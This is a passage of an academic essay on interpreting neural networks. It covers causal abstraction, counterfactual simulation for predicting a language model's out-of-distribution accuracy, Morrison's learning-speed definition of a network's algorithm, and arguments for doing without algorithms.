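Geiger and colleagues think that causal abstraction may be enough for implementation but not for explanation. They find it hard to imagine what more anyone could demand when explaining one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time. But researchers almost always also want to predict what the system will do with unfamiliar inputs and after more training. The task itself is often vague too. For example, nobody can list every text that a toxicity detector should catch.

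In Geiger and colleagues' example of the learner who compares pairs, replacing the faces with arrows works only if the state that meant "these two faces match" can also mean "these two arrows match". This is why they want the vehicles to be native to the way the system works. An alignment map that amounts to a lookup table has no entry for an arrow until its designer adds one, so it predicts nothing about arrows. They think this can partly justify a preference for linear maps, but they expect some native vehicles to have more complicated shapes.

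"Native" needs a test that is independent of generalisation. If it just meant "whichever vehicles turn out to generalise", saying that a network generalises because its vehicles are native would explain nothing. Kirsh's and Clark's standard could supply the test, because a researcher can use familiar inputs to check whether the next step uses a state easily, before testing the network on new inputs.

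The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2007) applies a similar idea to representation. According to Geiger and colleagues, he holds that we are justified in saying a network represents something only if the supposed representation plays a pivotal role in how the network generalises. They find this view sensible when the aim is to predict behaviour on a wide-ranging task.

Shea's condition works less well when a network is trained on every possible input. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on only some of the possible modular sums, so its success on the rest needed explaining. Suppose someone trained a similar network on all of them and it still turned the numbers into angles. It would follow the same steps, but Shea's condition would give us no reason to say that it represents angles, because it would have no new inputs to generalize to. Generalization therefore seems better as evidence for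 a representation than as a requirement for having one.

### Predicting when a language model will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a model's algorithm helps predict its success on altered tasks. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and used distributed alignment search to find the variables of an algorithm for each of five tasks. They then altered the tasks in ways that shouldn't matter, such as writing prices with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign.

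Their best method is called counterfactual simulation. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the algorithm has a variable for whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on the altered sentence and note whether it answers with the first or the second name.
2. Copy the part of its state that should carry this variable into runs on several ordinary sentences.
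3. Measure how reliably those runs now give the name in the same position.

If the copied state reliably controls the answer, the model probably applied its usual procedure to the altered sentence, so the method predicts that the model answered correctly.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer, and with probes trained to predict whether an answer was right. They scored each method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for five of the ten altered tasks:

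| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy before and after | Best confidence score | Probe on the last token | Probe on the algorithm's variables | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Mary and John, new language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
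| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, new wording | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten. The price task shows why the alterations matter. On ordinary prompts, the probe on the last token scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.627, apparently because it had relied on signs of success tied to the old format.

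The advantage was small where researchers knew little about the algorithm. The multiple-choice questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only their format, so the format was all the algorithm could describe. The result for prices also depended on knowing how to find the answer in the model's text. A simpler version of counterfactual simulation, which used the probabilities of the first few tokens, scored 0.624, no better than confidence.

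A sceptic could say that counterfactual simulation only measures how strongly a state pushes the model towards an answer, whether or not the algorithm is right. Parts of the state that matched the algorithm better in swaps were generally also better at predicting success, which partly answers this objection. But the relation disappeared when the match was nearly perfect, and some states in early layers matched well and predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not it goes on to give the right answer. They propose using prediction to choose between vehicles that do equally well in swaps.

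The method has to run the model on each new input and look inside it, so it is closer to a diagnosis than to a forecast from the algorithm alone. It would also miss some mistakes, such as when an altered sentence put the model cleanly into the state for "first name" but the correct answer was the second, because the copied state would still reliably control the model's answer. The score of 0.997 suggests that such mistakes were rare in that task.

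### When success and failure mislead

Success on new inputs doesn't always rule out a lookup table, because an input can be new to the researcher without being new to the network. The lookup network for train fares gets all six fares right, so a researcher who guessed the rule after testing three of them would see the network get the other three right too.

A table can also fill in gaps. Suppose a network stores the answers 4, 6, 8 and 10 for the inputs 1 to 4 and connects them with straight lines. It then matches 2x + 2 for every number between 1 and 4, including 2.5, where it gives 7. An input of 10 could reveal the difference, because a network that falls back on its nearest stored answer will give 10 instead of 22.

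Failure can also be misleading, because a network may run the right algorithm on badly encoded inputs. Suppose its early layers give up and down arrows the same code. It will classify an up arrow and a down arrow as a match, even though its later steps work correctly. A person who misreads a 7 as a 1 and then adds correctly makes the same kind of mistake.

A swap can show whether the network's encoding or its procedure failed. We copy the state for a mismatch from a run with faces into the run with the arrows. If the network now answers correctly, its encoding failed and its procedure is intact. (Huang and colleagues' swaps go the other way, from the new input into familiar ones, so they test the encoding.) An encoding failure refutes the claim that the network can compare any two pairs, but not the claim that it compares two verdicts once it has them.

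### Learning speed as a definition

The formulas 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) give the same output for every input, so testing a network on new inputs can't show which one it computes, but training it further might. Morrison proposes a "learning aptitude definition", which identifies the algorithm a network implements by how quickly the network learns other mappings from inputs to outputs. He compares an algorithm's parameters to knobs. A new mapping takes longer to learn if it requires turning more knobs, or turning them further.

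| What the network uses now | To learn 4x + 2 | To learn 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | One change, to 4x + 2 | Two changes, to 4x + 4 |
| 2(x + 1) | Two changes, to 4(x + ½) | One change, to 4(x + 1) |
| Four memorised answers | Four changes | Four changes |

A network that doubles first should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster, and one that adds first should learn 4x + 4 faster. One that has memorised its answers should show no preference. (Morrison's own table of values has a misprint. It gives 18 for an input of 4 under 4x + 4, which should be 20.)

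Morrison and colleagues trace the idea behind this test to Edward Tolman, who found in the 1940s that animals learned a route through a maze faster if they had already wandered around in it, and concluded that they had learned a map. They also note that Davies suggested a test of this kind in 1987 for certain linguistic algorithms. The test fits his idea of a common cause, since learning a new bicycle charge requires changing one weight in the shared fare network but three in the lookup network.

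Morrison first tried the test on two of the 101-parameter networks, which had both learned 2x + 2 from different random starting weights. When he retrained them, one was faster at learning 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and a third mapping of that form, and the other was faster at learning the versions that end in + 2. He concluded only that the first network doesn't implement 2x + 2 and might implement 2(x + 1), and that the second doesn't implement 2(x + 1) and might implement 2x + 2.

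The larger experiment used a hundred such networks and six pairs of new mappings, from 4x + 2 and 4x + 4 up to 20x + 2 and 20x + 20. A network counted as learning one mapping in a pair faster if its error on that mapping was lower for more than 60% of the early batches of training data. If at least five of the six pairs indicated the same algorithm, Morrison and colleagues attributed that algorithm to the network. They attributed 2(x + 1) to 54 networks, 2x + 2 to 13 and neither to 33.

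They calculate that if each pair were a coin toss, about 22% of networks would count as running an algorithm, so 67 out of 100 is far more than chance would produce. But the six pairs are very similar. Whatever makes a network learn 4x + 4 quickly will probably also help it learn 8x + 8, so the tosses aren't independent. The calculation shows that the networks differ in a consistent way, which may or may not be a difference in algorithm.

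The same method sorted image classifiers. In one task, the networks had to put four shapes into two groups, along with other features of the image. A network might detect each group of shapes jointly or each shape separately. A network with separate detectors should learn a new grouping quickly. Of 60 networks trained on flat shapes, the method classified 29 as using joint detectors and 24 as using separate ones. For 60 networks trained on solid shapes, the numbers were 20 and 36. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network’s algorithm*, describe a similar split among networks that classify ellipses.

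In the main experiments, the usual comparisons of activations and weights hardly showed these differences. For instance, a decoder trained to identify the assigned category from the weights of the networks that compute 2x + 2 reached at most 65% accuracy. These comparisons didn't include swaps, so interventions might still reveal a difference, at least in the image classifiers.

### Does the learning rule change the algorithm?

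The number of changes needed to reach a new mapping can differ between a formula and a network that computes it. The hand-built network that adds first computes 2(x + 1), but it also has a hidden weight of 1 that the formula leaves out. Raising the output weight from 2 to 4 gives 4(x + 1), and raising the hidden weight from 1 to 2 instead gives 2(2x + 1), which is 4x + 2. Each new mapping therefore takes only one change to the network.

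We can roughly estimate what gradient descent would do with this network if we assume that the hidden unit has no ReLU, the inputs are spread evenly from −50 to 50, and the steps are small. The multiplier of x settles long before the constant does, because an error in the multiplier raises the loss much more. By the time the multiplier reaches 4, the hidden weight has grown to about 1.66 and the output weight to about 2.40, while the bias is still close to 1. The network then computes about 4x + 2.4, which is much closer to 4x + 2 than to 4x + 4. It would therefore learn 4x + 2 faster, and the test would label a network that adds first as "double first".

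Morrison and colleagues give their own counterexample. Their hand-built network multiplies the input by one weight and a constant 1 by another, and both weights start at 2. With ordinary gradient descent, it learns 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, since only one weight has to change. With a second learning rule that also penalises any difference between the weights, it learns 4x + 4 faster, presumably because both weights can rise to 4 together. On the learning aptitude definition, changing the learning rule therefore changes which algorithm the network runs.

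Morrison accepts that an algorithm depends on the learning rule and the training data, and thinks this is less objectionable than it sounds. That dependence is still hard to accept if an algorithm is a procedure with intermediate results. Before any learning takes place, the network multiplies and adds the same numbers for an input of 3 under either rule. The definition is also hard to apply to systems that can't learn another mapping, such as a pocket calculator, which still follows some procedure when it adds.

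Morrison and colleagues leave open which test should take priority. One could rely on a search for parts, but then nobody yet has a reason to think that the learning test is reliable. One could instead rely on learning speed and accept that a network can implement an algorithm without having parts for the algorithm's steps. In 2025 they still cited Morrison's full defence of the definition as an unpublished manuscript.

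It seems better to treat learning speed as a property worth predicting. Geiger and colleagues say that an explanation of how a system adapts has to take its learning method into account. Someone who knows the network's parts and its learning rule can predict which mapping it will learn faster, as in the two hand-built examples. Inferring the parts from the speed is only as reliable as our knowledge of the learning rule. Morrison and colleagues add that the necessary retraining may be impractical for the largest language models.

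### Doing without algorithms

Because networks have few identifiable parts, some researchers conclude that algorithms are the wrong level at which to describe them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start by noting that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can usefully explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

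Lillicrap and Kording think trained networks are hard to reduce to a form people can understand because much of the world can't be compressed. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but Go needs so many that nobody knows the number. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could derive such facts from a general principle. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers couldn't readily compress networks for a standard image task below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't understand even the compressed versions. They therefore recommend studying what produces a network: its architecture, its learning rule and the objective it is trained on. They suggest that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

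Morrison lists them among those who deny that we can understand networks in terms of algorithms, but they are more cautious than that. They allow that someone may find a compact language for describing trained networks, but they set a high standard for it, requiring that a programmer be able to use it to write a powerful image classifier without training.

Their argument limits how much of a network's knowledge a short description can cover. It doesn't rule out an explicit procedure that draws on a lot of stored knowledge. A program that looks up words in a dictionary may have ten lines of code and an incompressible list of 100,000 words, but it still follows definite steps.

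The training code also doesn't fully determine what a network learns. The networks that combine card shuffles learned different mathematical representations when they started from different random weights. If Morrison and colleagues' categories mark a real difference, the same code and data also produced some networks that double first and others that add first.

Patricia and Paul Churchland reached a similar conclusion about algorithms decades earlier. According to Morrison and colleagues, critics of this kind prefer to describe networks with other tools, such as dynamical systems theory, which uses equations for how a system's state changes over time. Morrison and colleagues also name Cao and Yamins, whose 2021 paper is about "constraint-based intelligibility". The title suggests that Cao and Yamins would explain a system by the constraints on it instead of the steps it takes.

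*Harper's Fishing Nets*, a review of Paul Churchland's book *Plato's Camera*, describes his later alternative, in which the brain learns, without supervision, high-dimensional maps of abstract features of its environment. Recognising something then means, roughly, reaching the right place on a map.

But a network can have a map and also follow a procedure on it. The researchers who disagreed about the clock and the pizza agreed that the network arranges numbers in a circle, which is a simple map. Describing the circle more precisely wouldn't have settled how the network gets from the positions of two numbers to the position of their sum.
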